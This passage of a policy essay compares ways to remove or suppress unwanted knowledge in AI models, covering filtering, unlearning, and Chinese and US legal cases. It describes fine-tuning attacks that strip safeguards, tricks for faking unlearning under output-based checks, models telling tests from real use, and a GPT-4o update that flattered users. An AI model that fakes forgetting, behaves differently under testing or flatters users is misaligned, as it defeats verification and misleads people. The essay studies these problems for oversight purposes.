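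Anthropic researchers also tested filtering, in *Enhancing Model Safety Through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), cites that work as showing that filtering is highly effective at removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team's own experiments suggest that filtering works better as models grow. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the larger the model, the further the filtered version fell behind an unfiltered one on the excluded subjects. The gap stayed small on everything else. Their tentative explanation is that small models mostly learn general features of language, which help with any text, while large models also learn the specifics of each subject and so lose more when one is missing. They trained only one model of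 each kind at the two largest sizes, and even those are far smaller than the leading commercial models.

### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Filters make mistakes in both directions. According to Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. Their alternative, selective gradient masking, keeps all the text and controls where the model stores what it learns. The developer reserves a small part of the weights for the unwanted subject, say biology, and treats the training text in three ways:

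- Text labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights.
- For some of the text labelled as something else, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All remaining text, including any biology that the labelling missed, changes all the weights as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method tolerates labelling mistakes well because the reserved weights soon specialise in biology and also absorb most of what the model learns from unlabelled biology. In a trial with English and Spanish children's stories, the researchers left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as it would have learned from ordinary training on one million tokens.

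In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and used masking to remove biology. They then measured how much biology text the model needed to get back to the level of a normally trained one. It needed 92 million tokens, while models trained on filtered data needed 85 million or 92 million, depending on how strict the filter was. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, needed only 13 million. By this relearning test, which had a proper control, masking removed biology as thoroughly as filtering did. Masking took about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same quality on general text. However, the model was tiny, and the researchers measured only how well it predicted text, not whether it could answer questions or help with a dangerous task.

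Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects by adding separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run gave them the equivalent of five separately filtered models. When they labelled only half the data, their method removed the chosen subjects much more completely than filtering did. But their relearning test used only about half a million tokens, and they do not know whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

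A developer could give vaccine researchers a version of the model with the virology module and everyone else a version without it. If the public version runs on a server with the module switched off, the knowledge is still in the developer's weights, so it has only been suppressed. It is removed when the developer releases or keeps only a copy that lacks the module.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

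Masking and modules have to be in place when training starts. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to get a similar result with much larger models that had already completed their original training. These were mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers added eight new experts to every layer, trained the model to send text on hazardous biology to them, and then deleted those experts. They then used a light round of RMU to suppress what was left.

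Qwen3.5, a 35-billion-weight model from Alibaba, saw its WMDP-Bio score fall from 83.2% to 32.4%. Its score on MMLU, a general exam, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, its WMDP-Bio score rose only to 42.8%, while the score of a model treated with RMU alone went back up to 78.3%.

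The 42.8% is misleading for open-weight releases, because Jin and colleagues did this fine-tuning with the extra experts still attached and deleted them afterwards. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. When the researchers fine-tuned the version without them, it scored 63.0%, almost the same as the 62.9% it scored after the deletion but before the RMU step. A second model showed the same pattern (64.6% after fine-tuning and 64.3% before RMU). In these two models, fine-tuning seems to have undone the suppression but not the deletion. In a third, Google's Gemma 4, the score after fine-tuning was 55.7%, well below the 70.2% from deletion alone, so some of the suppression survived.

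So for Qwen3.5, the lasting part of the treatment removed only about a third of the model's score above guessing. The fine-tuning text left out the life sciences, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly someone could restore the rest of the lost score by fine-tuning on biology papers.

### Unlearning, then training a fresh copy

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to show how little a model's outputs reveal about its weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost matched the English-only model's on both English and Korean text. When they taught both models Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights only to imitate the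 English-only one, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. All three models would have passed a test of their outputs, although one still had Korean in its weights.

This suggests a way to make unlearning last. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, which hides the unwanted knowledge, and then trains a fresh model to imitate the result. The fresh model learns the visible behaviour without the hidden knowledge. In some of the experiments, models trained this way resisted relearning that knowledge nearly as well as models trained on filtered data.

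Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the copy is undamaged. As α approaches 1, less of the original survives, and the student needs more training to recover its useful abilities. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation needed to retrain from scratch, and the researchers had to label only 0.01% of the training data. These figures come from small models and artificial tasks, such as forgetting Korean or multiplication. The researchers also report greater resistance to relearning on WMDP.

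The result depends on which unlearning method is first applied to the teacher. In the arithmetic experiments, RMU damaged the skills worth keeping more than the best method did, left more of the unwanted ones, and led to a less robust student. Distillation also passes on any general benefit that the teacher gained from the disputed data. It might therefore satisfy a safety regulator but not an agency that, like the FTC, wants to deprive a company of what it gained from unlawful data.

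### Unlearning the facts behind a fact

A model that has unlearned a fact may still be able to work it out from other facts. If it loses the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retains the facts that Arthur Weasley is Ron's father and Ginny's father, it can infer that they are siblings. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with "deep" unlearning, which also targets the supporting facts. Its program searches the model for chains of facts that lead to the target. It gives each fact a weight, which is higher the more confident the model is about it, and picks the set with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain. In the Weasley example, removing one of the two facts about Arthur is enough.

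The researchers tested this on 100 facts from *Harry Potter* in a 27-billion-weight Qwen model. Their score runs from 0, if the supporting chains are as strong as before, to 1, if all of them are broken. These are the results with gradient ascent:

| What the model had to forget | Chains broken or weakened (score) | Answers about nearby facts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 100 target facts | 0.80 | 89% |
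| The targets and a minimal set of supporting facts | 0.93 | 75% |
| The targets and every supporting fact found | 0.96 | 71% |

The damage was much worse in a 31-billion-weight Gemma model, where forgetting every supporting fact with gradient ascent reduced both the nearby-facts score and a general reasoning score to zero. Forgetting only the minimal set avoided this but raised the forgetting score only to 0.69. The approach also became less effective as the list grew. In Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods dropped from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

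Wang and colleagues did not run a relearning test. Their score counts a chain as broken if the model gives a wrong answer or chooses "unknown" for any fact in it, so a method that only hides facts can score well. Deep unlearning blocks one way to recover a fact, but these experiments don't show that the fact is gone from the weights.

### Comparing the costs

The table lists the costs. An asterisk marks a cost that cannot be compared with the percentages, because the researchers measured it differently or gave no figure. The percentages are also hard to compare with each other, because they come from models of very different sizes.

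| Method | Weights in the model tested | Computing cost | Effect on other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | Any number | 100% of a training run | Loses only what the removed data taught |
| Splitting the data (Achille and colleagues) | Various | Only the affected part* | Can lower accuracy and slow down answers |
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Under 1% of a training run | None found in unrelated subjects |
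| Selective gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | 5–6% of a training run | Slight, and the extra computation makes up for it |
| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | Up to 5 billion | About one training run for five versions* | Slight |
| Unlearning, then distillation (Lee and colleagues) | About 100 million | 60–80% of a training run, on top of the original one | Depends on the unlearning method |
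| Removable experts (Jin and colleagues) | 35 billion | Further training of a finished model* | General exam score fell from 82.4% to 77.2% |
| Deep unlearning (Wang and colleagues) | 27 and 31 billion | 80 to 158 seconds of searching per fact, plus fine-tuning* | Usually damages nearby knowledge |

The percentages don't include staff time or the value of the lost knowledge. A model without knowledge of virology is less useful to a hospital, and that loss may matter more to a developer than the cost of electricity.

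### What a model can do without the knowledge

Even after perfect removal, a model may still produce the unwanted content. CommonCanvas could still draw Mickey Mouse because its developers had filtered its training pictures by licence rather than content. Bogen and colleagues warn that a developer can remove particular documents from the training data but not a general concept, which the model may piece together from harmless ones.

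Users can also supply the missing knowledge themselves. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, then gave their own models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the model's internal signals on a chosen subject, made this much harder, so suppression helped where removal could not. None of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract, though someone who already has the right document may not gain much from the model.

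Filtering seems to work best for precise knowledge that appears in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast this with tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can pick up these tendencies almost anywhere, and filtering has not reliably prevented them. By this reasoning, the exact text of an obscure novel should be easy to keep out. A bestseller is harder because a filter has to find every copy and long quotation on the web, but a model is very unlikely to infer 400 consecutive words of it.

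### How timing changes the price

The cost gap between removal and suppression therefore depends mainly on when the developer learns what it has to remove. For a $100 million training run, a data filter like that of O'Brien and colleagues would add about $0.8 million, less than the $1 million assumed for an output filter in the earlier cost model. Using the cost model's other figures, adding the data filter to an output filter would be worthwhile if the chance of a probe were above about 2%. Selective gradient masking would cost $5–6 million, so its threshold would be 11% to 13%. Data filtering should take up a smaller share of the budget for larger models, because the cost of checking a document stays the same as model size increases, while the cost of training on it rises.

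After training, the same removal would cost $100 million by retraining, or $60–80 million by distillation if the results for small models carried over. Suppression would still cost about $1 million. A sanction of $50 million could not justify either method of removal, even if every developer faced a probe.

Before training, developers know that instructions for biological weapons are dangerous, and they can obtain a list of the books in a pirate library, but they cannot know which private person will later ask for erasure or which author will turn out to have a valid claim. For these later claims, the developer can remove the material cheaply only when it trains its next model. Until then, the realistic choice is usually between suppressing the material and withdrawing the model.

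## Is it the law that makes developers choose suppression?

Developers mostly suppress unwanted material, and much of the law allows them to. But the law may not be the reason they do it, since a company might install the same filter in a country with no AI law.

The law could make a developer deal with material it would otherwise have ignored, or make it suppress material it would otherwise have removed. Only the second effect would show that output-level standards discourage removal. To test for this effect, we would have to ask what the developer would have done if the law had also covered the weights. If removal would have been too expensive anyway, the choice of legal standard made no difference.

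### Other reasons to suppress

Developers have several reasons to suppress material that do not depend on the legal test, and each leads to different predictions.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The legal test covers only outputs | Developers remove more where the law covers data or weights, and change course when the rule changes |
| Removal after training is too expensive or does not work | Developers remove what they can identify before training and suppress what they learn about later, whatever the law says |
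| The knowledge is useful | Developers remove material with no legitimate use but only suppress knowledge that also has good uses, even when removal is cheap |
| Filters are quick | A filter appears soon after a complaint, perhaps followed by removal in the next model |
| Reputation | Developers act on embarrassing outputs that no law prohibits, starting with the products most people see |

Several of these can be true at once, and the effect of the law depends partly on the cost of removal. In the earlier cost model, the sanction was never large enough to justify retraining a finished model, but filtering the data before training was so cheap that even a small chance of a probe could justify it.

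Jevan Hutson, one of the lawyers who ranked the methods of erasing personal data, said in a University of Washington School of Law podcast that organisations are very unlikely to throw out a model because one person wants their data deleted. He said "there really aren't the incentives" for structural removal, and called output suppression "extremely inexpensive". Staff in state attorneys general's offices told him that companies often call removal technically impossible. He disagrees, because methods exist at various costs.

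Hutson attributes developers' choice of suppression to cost and weak legal pressure. He notes that the FTC has ordered companies to delete models or other work derived from unlawfully collected data about nine times since 2019, and he thinks the threat of losing a whole model could persuade developers to plan for removal from the start. His view of incentives is a privacy lawyer's judgement rather than a measurement. But the FTC's orders are good evidence that law can cause removal. Everalbum is very unlikely to have destroyed its face recognition models without one, though those models were far cheaper to replace than a large language model.

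### China regulates both data and outputs

China is a good place to look for an effect of law because its rules cover training data as well as outputs. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that the Interim Measures of August 2023 prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment before release.

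The current standard for testing such services is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists 31 risks, ranging from incitement to overthrow the socialist system to age discrimination and copyright infringement. These are the main thresholds:

| What the assessors check | Threshold |
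|---|---|
| Each source of training data, by sample | The developer may not use it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| The filtered training data | At least 96% acceptable when people check 4,000 or more items, and at least 98% when software checks a tenth of the data |
| Answers to at least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| At least 300 questions the model should refuse | At least 95% refused |
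| At least 300 questions the model should answer | No more than 5% refused |

The last group includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse everything about China.

This standard explicitly requires refusals, so refusal training is not creative compliance. It defines "model-generated content" as the model's output before any other processing, so a separate output filter should not help a developer reach the 90% threshold. But none of the tests measures whether a fact remains in the weights. The standard mentions machine unlearning only as a way to deal with backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model.

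The thresholds for training data are high, but the datasets are so large that a lot of prohibited material can remain. A collection of one billion documents could pass the 98% check with 20 million prohibited documents still in it. Developers may also use foreign data if they combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. The draft of a companion standard, which covers training data in more detail, also classes criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem. It is available in English as CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had not found a public copy of the final text. In its note on the main standard, CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete so fiercely.

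### What Chinese models still contain

Chinese open-weight models can contain facts that they usually don't state. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, and checked the answers against more than 1,500 facts. Across ten answers to each question, a small Qwen3 model from Alibaba stated 26% of the facts. After further training on unrelated material, it stated 73%.

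The extra training contained nothing about the sensitive subjects, so it could not have taught the model these facts. Some may have been easy to guess, such as that people remember Tiananmen with candles, and the researchers had no control model that had never learned about these events. They also didn't sample censored subjects at random, but chose questions that a larger Qwen3 model answered very inaccurately but sometimes got right, and avoided those it always refused. The percentages therefore don't measure how much of all the sensitive information in the training data the model retained, but they make it very likely that the developer had suppressed a good deal of it without removing it. The censored models could also recognise their own false answers, in the best tests almost as well as an uncensored model.

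Three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1, scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty on these questions in ordinary use. They also stated many more of the facts when Casademunt and colleagues applied their most effective techniques.

Alibaba released both Qwen3 models before the current standard took effect, although it builds on technical guidance from February 2024. The results fit the legal explanation, because the rules require direct tests of refusals and allow some sensitive facts in the training data. They fit a practical explanation equally well. Removing every reference to Tiananmen from a web-sized dataset would be hard, and a developer that wants its model to know modern history may not want to try.

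### Does regulation explain the refusals?

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, while the other five refused no more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller for 30 less sensitive questions, so general differences in technology or in what customers want probably do not explain the whole gap.

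Pan and Xu also looked for a change over time. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate, ChatGLM, was the only one whose version predated the Interim Measures. But it came from a more academic background than the others, which might also explain the difference. Pan and Xu rightly say they have not established causation, since they could compare only one earlier model with three later ones from other developers.

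A refusal or a wrong answer also doesn't show whether the developer suppressed a fact or the model never learned it. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese nuclear scientist. It might have had the correct answer in its weights, or it might have made up an answer because censorship had kept most writing about him out of its training data. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, leaves open whether such restrictions come from the training data, fine-tuning or a later filter.

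Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They asked ten models for help with lawful political activities, such as organising a petition, and changed only the place names and the word for the government. In English, the four main Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests set in China, 24.0% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy, and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. General caution cannot explain a difference that large.

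Chinese regulation cannot explain all of it either. The American models in the same experiment refused 22.9% of the requests about China and none of those about the foreign democracy. Training data may account for some of this. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 also refused political content with negligible malicious intent. Unlike the petition experiment, that study found no effect of country on refusals, but the two used different prompts.

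Liu, Yu and colleagues did not find a reliable difference between Chinese and American developers as groups. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. It disappeared when they left out two American models. They also could not distinguish precaution against regulators from the side effects of ordinary safety training or the influence of training data.

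The regulator's reports give the most direct evidence of companies changing their behaviour under pressure. According to its account of a 2025 enforcement campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and other companies improved the software that blocks political and pornographic content. However, the regulator has an interest in making its campaign look successful, and the account doesn't show what the companies' models still contained.

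### Abuse images in training data

In most countries, possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime, and filtering a model's output does not make it lawful to keep them. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries suspected of linking to such images in LAION-5B, a public dataset of almost six billion captioned image links. Developers had used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion.

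LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links (about one in 2.6 million) that matched lists from child-protection organisations and Stanford.

Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model trained on the original dataset, stayed online longer. Thiel had recommended withdrawing models based on it that lacked safeguards. The company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, only in late August 2024, and described this as a planned retirement of old research models. The deletion removed nothing from the model's weights, and anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

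All five explanations predict that LAION would remove the links. The material was illegal and had no legitimate use, the lists made it fairly easy to find, and leaving it in place would have caused a scandal. The law on possession did not change in December 2023, and LAION acted because it had learned what its dataset linked to.

LAION withdrew the dataset immediately, while the model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. The law may explain the difference, since it clearly prohibits the images but its application to weights trained on them is much less certain. The cost of retraining does not explain the delay, because Runway could have taken the model down at any time. But the model was popular, and its usefulness may explain the delay just as well as the law does.

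### Weapons data

Some developers remove dangerous material from training data although no law specifically requires it. OpenAI said in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o that it had filtered the data for information hazards, including material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A year later it used the same filters for its two open-weight gpt-oss models. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, and its code of practice lists data cleaning as one of several possible safeguards.

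This counts against the idea that developers remove material only when the law forces them to. It fits the cost explanation well, because a developer can recognise much of this material before training and filter it out cheaply. Reputation is another plausible motive, since no company wants its model associated with a biological attack. Developers can also leave out a narrow set of documents and keep most of biology, so the subject's usefulness need not deter them from filtering.

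Legal risk could still have influenced developers, who might fear lawsuits after an attack or hope that voluntary precautions will discourage stricter laws. Release plans also matter. OpenAI could not rely on an output filter for the open-weight gpt-oss, but it had already filtered the training data for GPT-4o, whose weights it did not release.

### The names ChatGPT would not say

Around the start of December 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five other names that had the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. An article in the AI Incident Database attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that stops the output before it reaches the user.

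Some of these men had made legal complaints. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023 after ChatGPT made false statements about him. About a month later, a Techdirt reader noticed that ChatGPT was blocking his name. Scorza, a member of Italy's data protection authority, said he had filed a right-to-be-forgotten request under the GDPR, according to ZME Science. But Turley, an American law professor, said he had filed no lawsuit, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. Another man on the list said he had not asked OpenAI to exclude him.

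OpenAI gave only a partial explanation. It told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. It fixed the error within about a day, but the other names stayed blocked. A spokesman said in a statement carried by the Deccan Herald that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy". He would not comment on individual cases.

The timing of Hood's block suggests that his threat prompted it, but it doesn't show that OpenAI chose suppression over removal because the law allowed it. As with the Norwegian whom ChatGPT called a murderer, there may have been no false record in the training data to remove. Willison (2024) notes that the filter affected only the consumer apps and not the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. This limited reach also suggests a quick fix for a visible product. False statements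 made through the API could harm Hood's reputation too, though OpenAI may have expected fewer complaints about them.

OpenAI's general procedure for privacy requests is better evidence that the law prompts suppression. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* tells people that privacy laws such as the GDPR may let them ask the company to stop certain information about them "from appearing in ChatGPT responses". It says that people sometimes call this an "erasure" request, but the remedy it describes is suppression. OpenAI has gone further in at least one case, promising to filter a person's verified data out of future training.

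OpenAI's treatment of names and weapons data is the opposite of what legal incentives alone would encourage. It removed weapons material from training data though no law required it, but it offers to suppress personal information under a law that gives people a right to erasure. Timing explains this better than the law does. OpenAI could identify weapons material before training, but it usually learns which people object only after a model is in use. The law can explain part of the difference, because regulators have not required developers to retrain a model for one person. Even if a regulator did, a developer might prefer to withdraw the model from that regulator's country.

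### What evidence is missing

The law clearly makes some developers act. China's standard makes refusals a condition for passing its tests, OpenAI has a procedure for handling privacy requests, and FTC orders have forced companies to destroy models. There is much less evidence that output-level rules make developers suppress material they would otherwise have removed. None of these examples shows a developer rejecting an affordable way to remove material because a filter was enough to satisfy the law.

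A company's internal records could show whether the law led it to choose suppression. The best evidence would be a planning document from before training in which the company estimated the cost of a data filter, considered the legal risk, and concluded that it could safely do without the filter. Researchers rarely see such documents, but courts and regulators can demand them. For example, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada began investigating OpenAI in April 2023, after a complaint that the company had collected, used and disclosed someone's personal information without consent. It published its findings in 2026. In a similar investigation, regulators could ask why a developer chose a filter, as well as whether the filter worked.

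Researchers could also compare one developer's models from before and after a rule changed. Suppose the Munich ruling on memorised songs becomes final, and the share of test lyrics that a developer's models have memorised falls from 40% to 10%. That fall alone would be weak evidence that the ruling caused it, because the developer may have improved its training methods for other reasons. But if the share of memorised poems, which nobody had sued over, fell only from 40% to 35%, the ruling would be a plausible explanation for the other 25 percentage points of the fall in lyrics.

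The comparison would have to examine what the weights contain, since a model could recite fewer lyrics because of a better filter. Outsiders can test this most easily on open-weight models, but the developers of those models have the least reason to rely on filters. For models that run only on a company's own servers, researchers would need the company's cooperation or a court order.

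## When should the law ask for removal, and how could it check?

Lawmakers will probably have to choose a standard before anyone has that evidence. A general duty to remove unwanted material would be a poor choice, because suppression serves the purpose of many laws and costs much less. Lawmakers need to identify the cases where suppression does not serve the law's purpose, and find tests for those cases that a developer cannot pass just by suppressing the material better.

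### The case for judging outputs

Many laws aim to prevent harm that occurs only when content reaches someone. A newspaper loses a sale when a chatbot gives a reader the newspaper's article, and a false accusation damages a man's reputation when somebody sees it. A filter that works prevents both, whatever the weights contain. It can also catch material the model pieces together from other sources, which removal would miss.

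A filter may need the material that a removal duty would make the developer delete. Bogen and colleagues mention that Facebook once asked people to upload intimate images of themselves so it could find and take down copies posted without their consent. A strict duty to delete all such images could have prevented Facebook from doing this.

Removal can also prevent lawful uses. American copyright law allows parody and criticism, but a model with no knowledge of a novel will be little help to someone parodying or criticising it. None of the unlearning methods that Bogen and colleagues describe can distinguish a fair use from a copy that replaces the original, which judges also find hard to do.

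In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and legal scholars, make a fuller argument for output-level standards. They distinguish between containing information and being a copy. An encrypted PDF of a book contains as much information as a readable one, but they say it is arguably not a copy of the book if nobody has the key. Standard software reproduces the contents of a PDF exactly, whereas someone extracting a book from a model often has to supply part of it. For example, researchers got models to produce passages of *The Great Gatsby* by giving them other passages from the book. The user's role matters in American law. A court held that customers who recorded programmes on a cable company's equipment made the copies themselves, because they pressed the button.

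Haviv and colleagues also think that tests for memorisation often measure the wrong thing. The tests can count phone numbers and generic product images, which copyright may not protect, and miss a picture of Super Mario in a new scene, which may infringe although it copies no single training image. Some theoretical research suggests that models must memorise something in order to learn, so a complete ban on memorisation could make them worse at lawful tasks. Haviv and colleagues would have evaluators ask whether an output is substantially similar to the protected parts of a work, whether the similarity persists across varied prompts, and whether the model would have produced it without access to the original.

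The Super Mario example is hard to answer, so a test for memorised material cannot replace a test of outputs. The comparison with an encrypted file is weaker. Llama 3.1 70B produced almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words, so anyone who has seen the first page has the key. Haviv and colleagues accept that a model can contain copies, since some simple algorithms store their training data, and they limit their analysis mainly to American copyright law. A copyright judge may reasonably discount what a determined attacker can extract. Their argument does not carry over to a law meant to keep people from obtaining instructions for a pathogen, because that law has to stop such an attacker.

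### Where suppression fails

Suppression works only while the developer controls the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do that with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

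People have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Most users do not need the skill to do this themselves, because one capable team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for everyone else (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*).

Closed models have a similar weakness if customers can fine-tune them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning to undo the safeguards of Llama 2, an open-weight model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed one. A rule that applies only when a developer releases weights would not cover GPT-3.5 Turbo. A developer may also leave a safeguard out of some of its own products, as OpenAI did when it blocked certain names in ChatGPT but not in the service it sells to other companies.

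If a developer had no right to hold or use the data, a filter does not address the wrong. Bogen and colleagues add that removal may be enough on its own in such cases. If a woman complains that a company trained on her data without her consent, it may not matter that the retrained model can still infer the same facts from data that other people agreed to share.

| Situation | What the law should examine |
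|---|---|
| The developer runs the model, and harm occurs only when users see the content | Outputs of the finished product, including its responses to determined users |
| The developer offers some versions with fewer safeguards | Outputs of every version on offer |
| Customers can fine-tune the model on the developer's service | Outputs after fine-tuning, with any filters that still apply |
| Anyone can download the weights | What a capable person can get from the weights without any safeguards |
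| The developer had no right to hold or use the data | The training data, and whether any model still contains or benefits from it |

Only the last two rows call for removal or something close to it. One model can fall under several rows at once.

### Why clean outputs prove little

A legislature could adopt the strict technical definition of removal, which requires the model to be indistinguishable from one trained without the data. But Marino and colleagues note that measuring this isn't feasible for large models. Researchers instead rely on substitutes, such as the model's accuracy on the material it should have unlearned, and they usually calculate these from outputs that the developer controls.

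Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, show how a dishonest developer could exploit this. They worked with image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. To fake forgetting a whole category, they retrained only the last step of the model so that it gave confused answers about that category. To fake forgetting particular pictures, they left the model unchanged and added software that recognised those exact pictures and replied with answers the model had given for similar pictures it had never trained on. This second trick works much like Volkswagen's software, which recognised the official emissions test. On average, the first trick passed three standard output-based checks 97.0% of the time, and the second passed them 97.7% of the time.

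### Testing without the safeguards

The simplest improvement is to test the model with as few safeguards as possible, as the EU's code of practice already calls for in tests of dangerous skills. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. For a closed model, the tester needs the developer's cooperation or a regulator with the power to demand access. This adds little work, since the tester can put the same questions to a different version of the model.

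OpenAI ran similar tests on gpt-oss before releasing it, including fine-tuning it for harmful purposes. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. Other open-weight models scored about as well, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. Developers can learn from such tests what they are about to release, but a separate rule has to determine whether they may release it.

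A developer could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it sells, or by not disclosing a version without refusals. The model may also behave differently in a test, and Tse and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If the tester's questions don't bring out the material, the model may still be able to produce it.

### Relearning on a budget

A tester can also fine-tune the model to see whether the material comes back. Enough training will teach a model almost anything, so the law would have to limit the tester's resources. A rule might require that a tester with $10,000, public data and 5,000 training steps recover no more of the material than the same training would teach a model that never had it. For a long passage from a novel, the tester can skip that comparison, because a word-for-word match is enough evidence that the model still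 contained the passage.

The test's budget has to match the resources of real attackers. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. But Tse and colleagues expect that mainly well-resourced groups could retrain the largest models, because of the computing power and expertise required. The developer or a regulator could run the test on a closed model, and any well-equipped laboratory could run it on an open one.

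If the developer knows which attack to expect, it can train the model to withstand that attack and little else. Researchers often report that their own defences survive thousands of training examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attacked the same kinds of defence, the best held for only several hundred steps. An outsider should therefore choose the method of attack, and only after the developer has submitted the model.

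A failed attack does not prove that the material is gone. Testers can vary the training text, the number of steps, the size of each adjustment and many other settings, so trying every combination is impractical. Suppose one combination in ten would reveal hidden material. A tester who picks 20 at random has a 12% chance of missing it (0.9 to the power of 20), and needs 29 attempts to bring this below 5%. Even those attempts would cover only methods that somebody has already invented.

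### Records of the training data

Good records can support a claim that the developer never used a particular text, which no attack on the finished model can do. The developer has to keep the records during training so that an auditor can inspect them later. Ordinary logs should cost little compared with a training run, but the auditor has to trust them. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing the data. Such systems need suitable training procedures and infrastructure from the start, as Zhou and colleagues point out, so they cannot be used to verify how most existing models were trained. Another option is to look for the effects of a distinctive marker in the data, but somebody has to plant the marker before training.

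A dishonest developer can leave a dataset out of an ordinary log. Even an honest log can mislead, since it may list no copy of *Twilight* but include websites that quote most of the book. A record that the developer filtered the data doesn't show that the filter worked, and Casper and colleagues cite research in which one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. A complete record can establish that a document was absent, but not that the model lacks a skill it could have learned from other documents.

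### Looking inside the model

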